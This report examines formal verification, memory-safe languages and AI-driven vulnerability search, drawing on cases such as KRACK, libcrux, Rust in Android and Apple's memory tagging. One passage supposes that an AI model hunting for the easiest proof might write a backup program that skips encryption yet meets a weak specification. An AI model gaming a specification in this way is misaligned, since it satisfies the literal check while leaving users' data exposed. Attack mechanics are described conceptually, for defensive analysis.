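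Verified code is already in wide use. Firefox has included routines from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, since 2017. Chrome uses arithmetic code from Fiat Cryptography, an MIT project whose software generates each routine together with a proof that it is correct. The messaging service Signal extended its protocol's protection against quantum computers in 2025, and it rechecks proofs about the 2025 code when its developers change it.

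Most of these proofs show that the code computes the right function. Showing that an attacker can't read the messages also requires a security reduction, like the one for Lamport's signatures. Buterin describes a project to write such a reduction for Signal's key exchange in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its theorem is that anyone who learns something about the key just by listening could also solve a standard problem related to the discrete logarithm. A machine check can catch errors that reviewers miss, like the one in the published proof for KINDI. But it can't make the underlying problem harder, and a large quantum computer would solve this one.

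A verified library can also contain unverified code. Buterin cites faults in unverified parts of one such library, libcrux.

### Goals that are simpler than the program

Buterin published his essay in May 2026, when many people expected AI to make secure software impossible. In the post announcing it, which MyToken reproduces, he said he had "a much more optimistic take". He thinks AI's ability to find flaws is a serious problem for a transitional period, after which defenders will be better off than before. He is counting not only on formal verification but also on safer programming languages, better testing, and dividing programs so that a flaw in one part can't spread.

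His main claim about verification is that it works best when the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. One of his examples is a STARK, a short certificate that somebody ran a program correctly, so that others don't have to run it again. The software is extremely complicated, but its goal fits in a sentence. Given a certificate that program *P* turned *x* into *y*, either *P*(*x*) = *y* or somebody has broken the hash function that the method relies on.

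Buterin's harder example is the software that runs Ethereum's contracts. What it should do can't be stated in a single sentence, so the plan is to write a slow, readable version in Lean and prove that the fast version always gives the same answer. People then need to inspect only the readable one. Buterin concedes that any flaw in the readable version will also be in every program proved equal to it, though he thinks such a flaw is less likely than one in some current implementation.

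He has a stake in the answer, and both projects were unfinished when he wrote. But the successes so far fit his rule reasonably well. A compiler's goal is that the output behaves as the source does, and the goal of each arithmetic routine can be stated in one line. seL4 fits less well, since its top-level specification ran to 4,900 lines, and it took by far the most work.

The rule also explains why most software won't be verified soon. Stating what a word processor should do, for example, takes nearly as long as describing the word processor in full.

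### When AI writes the proofs

AI models can now write many of the proofs that used to need a specialist. The model's reliability doesn't matter much, because a checker tests every step. If a model writes 99 wrong proofs and one sound one, the checker rejects the 99 and accepts the sound one.

Measured success rates vary widely with the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested standard models on 12,504 specifications, mostly for short functions. For each one, a model had to write a program and a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, but on only 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. In *Verina*, a 2025 benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, the best model wrote a correct program for more than 60% of the tasks and proved fewer than 5%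 correct in one attempt.

These rates probably greatly understate what the models of late 2026 can do, since those models have since written the long machine-checked proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the tasks involve short functions, which have few invariants and none that hundreds of other functions must preserve. Even a perfect score on them would not show that a model could verify a kernel.

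Some evidence comes from larger programs, though it is a company's description of its own work. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, says that AI models often missed bugs in ordinary reviews of its C++ code but found them when asked to prove the code correct. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) repeats the claim but gives no success rates. The claim is plausible because a reviewer can overlook an awkward case, whereas a proof checker rejects any proof that doesn't deal with it.

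In November 2026 Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence were trying to verify software with AI and Lean. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, told him that the methods behind recent mathematical proofs can also verify software. The companies train models by trial and error, and hope to do in hours or days what takes human experts years.

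Metz also gives reasons for doubt. Training a model to verify code is much harder than training it to do mathematics, because software is messier. Somebody has to write the specification before the model can prove anything. And even a verified application may behave in ways that let attackers in, because its designers can't foresee everything people will do with it.

seL4's top-level specification took one person four months to write, less than 2% as much work as the proof, which took about 20 person-years. If AI had written the proof without human help, it would have saved most of this work. Repairing proofs would also take less work, which would make verification practical for programs that change more often.

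But the specification also got better because people were working on the proof. The first stage led the seL4 team to make about 300 changes to it, and about half of all the changes at that stage dealt with bugs in the design. A team that hands the proof to a model needs some other way to notice such mistakes. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, asks how anyone will know that what a model has proved corresponds to reality. He first suggests using programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that people can compare the description with what they know.

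The backup program shows why somebody still has to read the specification. The obvious requirement is that restoring a backup returns the original file, for every file *f* and key *k*:

restore(*k*, backup(*k*, *f*)) = *f*.

This is a good goal by Buterin's standard, because one line covers thousands of lines of code for compressing, splitting and encrypting files. But a program that copied the files without encrypting them would also meet this goal, and a model looking for the easiest proof might well write that program. The firm must also specify that everything it sends to the storage company is first encrypted with AES, under a key that never leaves the firm.

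## Finding what a proof or a cipher leaves uncovered

Suppose the backup firm now has a program with a machine-checked proof that it encrypts everything with AES before sending it to the storage company. An attacker could still read the backups if the key came from a predictable random number generator, or if they stole the office computer that holds the key. The proof would still hold in both cases, so the firm needs a way to find such gaps itself.

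### An audit in five steps

1. Write the security claim in one sentence, naming what the product protects, from whom, and in which version.
2. List the trusted computing base, including any people who have to do something correctly.
3. Label each part as proved, tested or assumed.
4. Check the labels. For a proof, read the exact statement and find out when somebody last ran the checker on the code that customers receive.
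5. Spend most of the remaining time where a proved part relies on one that isn't.

For the firm, steps 2 and 3 might produce this:

| What has to work | Label |
|---|---|
| The program encrypts everything it sends | Proved |
| The library's AES code computes AES | Proved, for one version |
| The compiler translates both correctly | Tested |
| The random number generator is unpredictable | Tested, though tests catch only crude failures |
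| AES has no practical shortcut | Assumed, after decades of failed attacks |
| The processor follows its manual | Assumed |
| Nobody steals the key from the office | Assumed |

The developers of mlkem-native, a free implementation of ML-KEM, publish an audit of this kind for their own code. They ask whether the specification expresses what users need, whether the mathematical model matches the real machine, and whether the proof checker is reliable. They have proved that the assembly code for the main Intel and Arm processors gives correct results and stays within its memory. For the C code, they have proved only that it avoids memory errors, overflows and similar faults. Nobody has proved that the C code computes ML-KEM, so they rely on tests for that. In its slides, Amazon Web Services (2026) counts 191 proofs about the C code and 36 about the assembly.

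Some assembly routines have two specifications, one for each set of proofs, and the developers keep them consistent by hand. One routine is proved correct for inputs up to 8,191, and the C proofs require every caller to stay below 8,192. If somebody mistyped that limit as 8,912, the C proofs could still succeed, but the program might pass the routine inputs that its own proof doesn't cover.

### Two sound proofs with a gap between them

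WPA2 is the system that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a device joins a network, the two sides exchange four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The device replies with its own. Both sides combine the two numbers with a secret they already share to make a session key.
3. The access point confirms that it has the key.
4. The device acknowledges this, installs the key and starts sending encrypted data.

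Researchers proved this handshake secure in 2005, and nobody found a weakness in it for 14 years after its introduction. *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef's summary of his 2017 work with Frank Piessens, shows how to defeat it without learning the key. The attack, known as KRACK, exploits the rule for resending lost messages. If the access point doesn't receive message 4, it resends message 3, and the device reinstalls the same key. This resets the device's packet counter to its starting value.

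The counter matters because the device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of digits computed from the key and the packet number. When the numbers restart, the device repeats the same streams, in effect reusing a one-time pad, and an attacker who knows the contents of one packet can read another with the same number. To cause the reset, the attacker copies the access point onto a different radio channel, relays the traffic, and blocks message 4.

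The 2005 proof guaranteed that the session key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner. Both guarantees held during the attack. But the proof did not model when a device should install the key, so it did not exclude installing it twice. The encryption method had its own proof, which assumed that no packet number repeats under the same key. Both proofs were sound, but nobody had shown that the handshake satisfied that assumption.

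The damage depended on the encryption method. With the most common one, based on AES, attackers could read and replay packets but not forge them, while with two others they could forge them too. Some Android and Linux devices installed an all-zero key, apparently because the Wi-Fi standard suggested wiping the key from memory after use. Windows and iOS devices avoided the main attack only because they violated the standard by ignoring repeats of message 3, and they were still vulnerable to a variant that targeted the key shared by all devices on a network.

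Software updates could fix this by preventing the counter from resetting for a key already in use. Researchers later built a model in which repeated packet numbers do leak information. The model reproduces the attack, and they used it to prove that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret. An auditor could have found the gap earlier by listing each assumption in the encryption proof and asking which part of the system guarantees it.

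### Where the faults were in three verified systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one fails. They have to agree on the order of changes even when messages arrive late, twice or never, and programmers often get this wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 faults found in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs.

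| Where | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and its server crashed on a partial one |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program if a signal from the operating system interrupted them |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out a duplicated request twice |

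One of the Verdi faults let a client hide a second command inside the name of the record it asked for. The server answered both commands, and afterwards the client received each answer one request late.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the part covered by proofs, and found none. They did find many protocol errors among the known faults in mature systems without proofs. The comparison suggests that verification removed the faults it was meant to remove. But they tested only three verified prototypes and did not examine the operating systems or hardware underneath, so the comparison provides little evidence about those layers.

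The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically came to a few hundred lines, while each system had between 20,000 and 54,000, so a tester can concentrate on a small area. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools that does this and detects 13 of the 16 faults. They designed it after finding those faults, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Proofs that nobody ran

Unverified code is harder to test when the documentation is wrong about which code is unverified. The main complaint about libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen, was that its documentation got this wrong.

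In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that the cryptographic library libcrux gave different outputs on different machines, as Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) recounts. Some Arm machines lacked a processor instruction that the library used, and the unverified fallback code received the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), this produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

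In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 faults in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library. Nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs. In one of the nine, versions of the code for different processors ordered bytes inconsistently, which he says caused decryption failures in Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and began reusing numbers, the same condition that KRACK exploited.

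Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the early reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He accepted that verified libraries have bugs but said they appear mostly in the unverified parts. He described libcrux as young and not fully verified, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's consultancy, responded the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which reports three errors and calls Cryspen "CE Labs".

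One error is a rounding mistake in the specification of ML-KEM. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. The specification divides by a power of two, such as 16, but adds 1,664, which is half of 3,329 (rounded down), the divisor in the function above it. With 16 as the divisor, 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 1,664/16 = 104. Another error leaves out an encryption step. The third is in a proof, which includes the claim that every 12-bit number (0 to 4,095) fits into a single bit.

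A proof checker should reject that claim immediately, but the build settings made it accept slow proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever changed the setting, yet the documentation listed the file as fully verified. Bhargavan's post says that all code must pass verification again before any change is accepted. These accounts conflict, but a customer can check the public build files.

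Despite both specification errors, the program people run was correct. A checker can't prove that a correct program matches a wrong specification, so running the proofs would have exposed them. The errors are therefore weak evidence against formal verification and much better evidence against relying on a table of ticks. Two other faults, in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures, however, affected the running program. Symbolic Software (2026) records that Cryspen fixed them on 4 March and credited the finder.

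Kobeissi calls it *verification theatre* when a developer claims a proof that nobody has checked. He uses *verification facade* for a proof that somebody did check but that covers less than it appears to. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) gives three ways this can happen, with examples from hax, the tool that translates libcrux's code for the proof checker:

- The model differs from the program. In the model, a number that grows too large stops the program. In the released version it wraps round, so that with 8-bit numbers 250 + 10 gives 4.
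- The proof depends on an assumption that nobody enforces. A programmer can tell the checker to assume that a certain bit is 0 just after the code has set it to 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every later claim in that function passes.
- The tools can't express the property that matters. The checker had no definition of rotating a number's bits, so it could not tell a rotation by 16 places from one by 15, which would produce a weak cipher.

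Kobeissi wrote these examples himself to test the tool. They show what a checker can let through rather than what libcrux contains, and he agrees that hax gives real guarantees for simpler code. An auditor can use the same method by planting an obvious error in the program and running the proofs. If the proofs still pass, they don't cover that part of the program.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but says the two projects differed in how well they stated the limits of their proofs and how regularly they ran those proofs. AWS, for example, publishes a table of caveats alongside its results.

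### When the proof itself is an attack

A proof can also be correct but assume an attacker who is too weak. In 1979 Michael Rabin published a function that is provably as hard to reverse as factoring. To use it for encryption, the recipient chooses two large primes and publishes their product *N*. A sender encrypts the message *m* by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by *N*:

*c* = *m*² mod *N*.

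Anyone who knows the primes can find the square roots of *c*. There are usually four, and the recipient picks the one that makes sense.

The proof is a security reduction. Suppose somebody has a machine that finds square roots modulo *N*. They can use it to factor *N*, here with 77 as a small example:

1. Pick a random number, such as 10, and square it. The result is 100, which leaves 23 after division by 77.
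2. Ask the machine for a square root of 23. The four roots are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the machine can't know which one we started with.
3. If it answers 45, subtract 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, a prime factor of *N*.

An answer of 32 also works, giving 11. The other two answers don't help, so the method succeeds half the time and can be repeated. For an attacker who sees only the public key and encrypted messages, breaking the scheme is therefore as hard as factoring.

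But the recipient also owns a machine that finds square roots. An attacker who sends it the number 23 and sees the answer can carry out the steps of the proof and recover the private key. This is a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, and it can be realistic, since many servers decrypt whatever they receive. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a recorded session using only a web server's error messages, after sending it about a million specially chosen messages.

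The usual repair is to add a fixed pattern to each message and make the recipient reject anything without it. The attacker's random squares then almost never produce an answer. But the reduction needs those answers, so the original proof no longer works. Cryptographers later designed padding with proofs of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, though they generally had to treat a hash function as perfectly random.

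### The argument over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes made a wider case against such proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004. They objected that the phrase "provable security" suggests certainty, when the results are conditional and often hard to interpret. One of their examples was OAEP, a padding method that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published in 1994. People widely believed it had been proven secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks until Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof in 2001. Others soon repaired the proof for RSA, the scheme that mattered most in practice, but with a weaker guarantee.

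Koblitz and Menezes also pointed out how much a reduction can lose. The reduction for Lamport's signatures divided the forger's chance of success by 512, which is tolerable. But if a reduction loses a factor of 2⁶⁰ and the underlying problem takes 2¹¹² steps, it guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes 2⁵² steps, which a large company could carry out. They did not want cryptographers to stop writing such arguments, but preferred to call them "reductionist".

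Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, answered in 2006 with *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, which attributed the criticism to misconceptions about theoretical research. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell give a more useful defence in their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*. They accept that a scheme with a proof may still fail in practice, but argue that an attacker must target either the definition of security or the assumptions, so defenders know what to keep examining.

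The cases in this report fit that defence fairly well. Rabin's proof excluded attackers who could request decryptions, and SIKE's assumed that publishing some extra points was harmless. Both weaknesses were in conditions that a reader could have found in the proof, but somebody still had to recognise the danger, which took 11 years in SIKE's case. Koblitz and Menezes are right that a buyer who hears only the word "proved" learns very little.

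### Time and electricity

A cipher's definition describes its inputs and outputs, but a real device also takes time and uses power. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a calculation takes can reveal a secret key. Similarly, a program that compares a guess with a password letter by letter and stops at the first difference takes longer when more of the first letters are correct, so an attacker who can measure that time can work out the password one letter at a time.

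Programmers avoid this by making sure that secrets never affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. mlkem-native has proofs that its assembly routines have this property wherever they handle secrets. The proofs cover branches, memory access and instructions known to vary in speed, but not *speculative execution*, in which a processor guesses what it will need and starts work early, or changes in the processor's clock speed. Either can leak information. The C code has no such proof, but the developers test it with many compilers.

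Compilers need checking because they can undo a programmer's precautions. In 2024 Antoon Purnal showed that Clang, a popular compiler, turned a carefully written part of Kyber's reference code into a branch that depended on the secret when run with some settings. He recovered a key in about ten minutes by timing the decryption on the same computer. Bhargavan says that Cryspen doesn't prove that libcrux's compiled code resists side channels.

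Leaks through power use are harder to deal with. In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published a method of recovering a key by measuring a chip's power use over many encryptions and averaging out the noise. The main defence is *masking*, which splits each secret value into random shares that reveal it only when combined. In 2003 Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner proved that suitably masked circuits reveal nothing to an attacker who reads only a limited number of wires. In 2014 Alexandre Duc, Stefan Dziembowski and Sebastian Faust extended the guarantee to cover attackers who take noisy measurements of the whole circuit.

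With enough noise, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares. Suppose each extra share multiplies the measurements needed by 100. An attack that took 1,000 measurements without masking would take 10 million with three shares, while the chip's work would rise roughly ninefold. Such an imbalance makes a defence durable, but the proofs assume that each share leaks separately. In real chips, signals can briefly mix two shares, so laboratories still have to test the finished device.

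### Whether attackers just go round

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, said in his Turing Award lecture that cryptography "is typically bypassed, not penetrated". KRACK is an example, since it left both AES and the session key intact. If attackers always take the easiest route, making a hard route harder seems to achieve nothing.

Strengthening one part of a defence does not help against an attacker who still has an easier route. Suppose it costs $5,000 to trick an employee into giving up the backup key and $50,000 to exploit a flaw in the backup program. If the firm spends money to raise the second figure to $5 million, the cheapest attack still costs $5,000. The stronger program can even do harm if the firm stops training its staff because it believes the backups are safe.

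But attackers don't all have the same routes. The storage company already holds the encrypted files, and a dishonest employee there could copy them without leaving a trace. To go round the cipher, that employee would have to break into the firm or deceive its staff, which is riskier and easier to notice. Someone who steals keys also has to start again at each firm, whereas someone who could break AES might read every customer's backups. In the earlier formula, going round the cipher often means a much higher *R*.

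The strong part of a defence also leaves reviewers less to check. HACL*, the verified library that Firefox uses, has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan reports that in nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while faults in the unverified C were more common. A reviewer who concentrates on those 1,800 lines can spend about 75 times as long on each line as in a review of the whole library, though the specifications and compilers still need some review.

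This advantage depends on the remaining routes being few and known. The helicopter's engineers could list every connection between the camera and the flight computer, and let the Red Team attack from inside the camera. The owner of the oil plant can't list every route a drone might take, so protecting one storage tank perfectly would only move the attack to another.

### Gaps, symptoms and checks

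| Gap | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing property | One proof assumes something that no other part guarantees | Match every assumption to the part that has to meet it |
| Unverified surroundings | Faults appear in code for networks, disks or unusual processors | Send split, repeated and lost messages, and test on every supported machine |
| Unchecked proof | The documentation and build settings disagree | Run every proof from scratch, then plant an error and run them again |
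| Wrong specification | Simple inputs such as zero give odd results | Run the specification on the standard's published test values |
| Model unlike the product | The release uses a different compiler, setting or processor from the proofs | Compare the shipped code with the code that the proofs cover |
| Wrong attacker | The proof's attacker can only listen | List everything a stranger can make the real system do |
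| Physical leak | Time or power use changes with the secret | Measure the finished product on real hardware |
| Easier route | The strongest part gets most of the budget | Estimate the cost of each route for each attacker in the threat model |

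## Removing classes of software flaw and finding the rest

Most software will never have a full machine-checked proof, but a programming language can rule out one kind of mistake in every program written in it. Memory errors are the kind most worth ruling out. A language provides *memory safety* if its programs can't read or write memory they aren't allowed to access. C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, don't provide it, and the array check that accepted −1 is a typical result. According to Google (2024), the industry norm is for 70% of vulnerabilities to come from memory errors.

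A defender can make the remaining flaws harder to exploit, or find them before attackers do. Searching ends the cycle of attack and patch only if the flaws eventually run out, and people disagree about whether they will.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

Rust is a newer language that can do the same low-level jobs as C and C++. Unless the compiler can tell that an array index is in range, the program checks the index as it runs and stops if it is out of range. An attacker who sends −1 can crash the program but can't change its memory.

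A harder case is *use after free*. Suppose a browser keeps a record of each open tab. When the user closes a tab, the browser frees that record's memory for other uses, but another part of the browser still holds the old address. An attacker can then fill the memory with data from a web page. The next time the browser uses the old address, it treats the attacker's data as a tab record.

Rust's compiler prevents this with three rules:

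1. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use.
2. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but no loan can outlast the value.
3. At any moment, either any number of borrowers can read the value or a single one can change it.

The second rule stops the browser from keeping the old address. The third catches a subtler mistake. Suppose a program notes the address of the third item in a list and then adds an item. If the list has outgrown its space, the program moves the whole list, and the noted address points to freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts this code, but Rust's compiler rejects it because the code changes the list while another part of the program is still reading it.

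The compiler checks the borrowing rules before the program runs, so the checks don't slow the program down. In effect, the compiler proves one fixed property of every program without anyone having to write a specification.

Some code has to go beyond these rules, for example to control hardware. Programmers mark it `unsafe` and take responsibility for what the compiler can't check. The trusted computing base therefore includes the unsafe code, the compiler, and any C code that the program calls. Rust also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistake, so a memory-safe backup program could still fail to encrypt its files.

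### Android since 2019

Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. The Hacker News (2025) reports the number of memory vulnerabilities for 2019, and Google reports the other figures in the first two rows below. The third row is calculated from these figures, assuming they all cover the same set of flaws.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory vulnerabilities | 223 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
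| Share of all Android vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| Other vulnerabilities | About 70 | About 114 |

Memory vulnerabilities in Android fell by 84% in five years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all vulnerabilities for the first time. The decline had no obvious effect on other vulnerabilities, which rose by about 60%, perhaps because there was more code.

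The team left most of the old C and C++ in place, yet the number of memory errors fell quickly. Google attributes this to the age of the code, since people find and fix flaws over time and unchanged code has fewer and fewer. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average and the decline is exponential, 1,000 flaws fall to about 135 after five years and 18 after ten. Most memory errors were in recent code, so writing new code in a safe language removed their main source.

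This calculation counts only the flaws people found, so old code can look cleaner than it is if its remaining flaws were too obscure for the tools of the time. The AI searches of 2026 have since found many flaws in software that had been in use for years. Old code is therefore more worth searching thoroughly than the 2024 figures suggested, though that doesn't weaken the case for writing new code in Rust.

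Vander Stoep also compares how often the errors occur. Android had about five million lines of Rust in 2025, and its developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, which they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for C and C++. One case is a small sample, but even five or six would leave Rust with about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. A bigger problem is that the Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If they had found only a tenth of them, Rust's rate would still be 500 times lower than that of C and C++.

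Rust seems to have saved Android's developers time, at least once they knew the language, although the usual objection to such a change is its cost. According to Vander Stoep, changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of that size. He compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but the teams chose which jobs to do in Rust and may have chosen easier ones. If the saving is real, the running cost *c* in the break-even formula is negative, and the defence breaks even sooner.

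A team that can't rewrite everything should start with code that reads data from untrusted sources. Google did this with the modem in its Pixel 10 phones. The modem contains tens of megabytes of compiled C and C++, and attackers can reach it remotely. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that in 2026 Google added a Rust component to read the modem's DNS messages, which the phone uses to translate internet names into addresses.

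### Catching memory errors in hardware

Rewriting decades of C++ is too expensive for most companies, so processor designers have looked for ways to protect existing code. In memory tagging, the processor gives each small block of memory a tag, and each address carries the tag of the block it should lead to. If the two tags differ, the processor stops the program.

Arm's version uses a four-bit tag for every 16 bytes, so there are 16 possible tags. When a program frees the closed tab's record, it changes the block's tag. The old address still carries the old tag, so using it causes a crash. An attacker guessing at random has a one-in-16 chance of picking the new tag. An exploit that needs three independent guesses works on average once in 4,096 attempts, and nearly every failure causes a crash that somebody may notice.

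The tag works like a secret key only four bits long. It is still useful because a wrong guess usually ends the attack, whereas an attacker could try all 16 keys of a four-bit cipher instantly and without risk. But an attacker who can find out the tag doesn't need to guess, and tagging doesn't stop a program from overwriting the wrong part of a block it is allowed to use.

In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which TechRadar describes as hardware-level checks that stop malicious code from reaching data it shouldn't. It builds on Arm's tags and adds measures to keep attackers from learning them. Apple put it in the A19 chip for the iPhone 17 and later in the M5 chip for Macs.

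In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an exploit that got past MIE and corrupted the memory of the macOS kernel on an M5. Calif believed it was the first public exploit of its kind. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026), one researcher found the flaws on 25 April, two more joined the work, and they had a working exploit by 1 May. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the HAWK attack, helped to identify the flaws and write the exploit.

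Calif held back its 55-page technical report until Apple had released a fix. The announcement alone doesn't show how much of the work the model did or how often suitable flaws turn up. But a few experts with a good model needed less than a week to break MIE, which is little effort for a protection that Apple had promoted as a leading feature of the chip. Calif says MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof" and that attackers with the right flaws can get past it.

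In *Security Technology Arms Race*, Dowd (2021) divides the cost of attack tools into finding a flaw, turning it into a reliable exploit, and keeping the exploit working. Tagging mainly raises the second cost, which increases the one-off cost *F* in the earlier formula. But once an exploit works without guessing, the cost per target *R* is still close to zero, so tagging makes attacks more expensive but isn't a durable solution. Rust does better for the memory errors it covers because it removes the flaw itself.

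The two approaches still work well together. Android's one near-miss in Rust was in unsafe code, which wrote past the end of a block of memory. The system's memory allocator had surrounded that block with inaccessible memory, so the program would have crashed before an attacker could exploit the error.

### Why more searching can help the attacker first

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The defender immediately fixes everything found. The attacker can then use only the flaws that the defender missed, and expects to have

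1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 |
| 25% | 250 | 187.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | 187.5 |
| 95% | 950 | 47.5 |
| 99% | 990 | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1.0 |

When an attacker and a defender each find 5% of the flaws in a program, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can still use nearly all of its flaws after the defender fixes what it found. As both sides' tools improve, the number of flaws left to the attacker rises until each side finds half of the total, then falls.

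This is a simple case of the model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), the source of the claim that investment first favours attackers and later defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare defence to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because attackers can walk round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border more than doubles its value.

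The table also gives defenders reason not to expect an early victory. If both sides go from finding 1% of the flaws to 99%, the attacker still has 9.9 usable flaws on average. One may be enough for an attack, and the average falls below one only when both sides find more than 99.9%.

Defenders are better off when an attacker needs several flaws at once. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a restricted process called a sandbox. An attacker usually needs one flaw in the code that displays web pages and another to get out of the sandbox. The defender can stop this attack by removing every flaw of either kind. It makes sense to concentrate on the smaller piece of code, as the helicopter's engineers did when they relied on seL4 to contain a hacked camera.

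Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two searches are independent, that nobody adds flaws in the meantime, and that finding flaws doesn't get harder as they run out. The first assumption matters a great deal. If each side finds half of 1,000 flaws, independent searches leave the attacker with 250 usable ones. The attacker has none if both sides use the same tool and find exactly the same flaws, and 500 if the attacker finds only flaws the defender missed.

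### What people found before AI joined the search

For a long time, the evidence suggested that defenders were far to the left of the peak. In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that attackers were unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders were fixing, so looking for more would barely reduce attackers' supply of flaws. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of exploits for flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this the most sophisticated study of rediscovery up to then, but not conclusive.

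Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* gives estimates from a model by Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bug bounty programme. Attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9% in young software but only 0.8% in mature software, presumably because the easy flaws had gone and each side was finding different hard ones. In the simple model, the defender's *p* is the share of the attacker's finds that the defender also has. On that reading, defenders of mature software were finding less than 1% of the remaining flaws, and attackers kept over 99% of their finds.

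Paying more people to look for flaws was therefore a slow way to reduce attackers' supplies of them. Moussouris also recommended paying for better search tools, such as a *fuzzer*, which feeds a program enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. But people have to set up a fuzzer separately for each part of a program. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, says that large parts of important programs went untested because of this work, and that attackers deliberately looked there.

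He calls this a *sparse* search, in which each side examines a small part of the code. An AI model can read all of it without special preparation, which makes a *dense* search possible for the first time. He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, has found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If so, too few old flaws remain in that code for any later model to find as many.

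Chauvin calls his figure a best guess, and it's the weakest part of his argument. Even if it's right, a defender who has found 75% of 1,000 flaws faces an attacker with up to about 188 usable ones, provided the attacker searches independently and just as well. The figure also covers only programs that somebody has reviewed. Chauvin is optimistic because he thinks most severe flaws are easy to recognise once somebody reads the right code. The exceptions he lists are mostly use-after-free errors, flaws that depend on the timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Rust prevents use-after-free errors, so it is most useful against a kind of flaw that he expects to be among the hardest to find by searching.

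### Firefox and Project Glasswing

Firefox is the best-known test of a dense search. Its developer, Mozilla, first used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 then fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that a single such flaw would have been an emergency in 2025.

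Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. The first claim is true by definition for any fixed program. Mozilla gives two arguments for the more important second claim. First, the model found no flaw that an outstanding human researcher couldn't have found, and there was no type of flaw that people could find but the model couldn't. Second, Firefox's code is modular so that people can reason about one part at a time, which should limit how strange its flaws can be.

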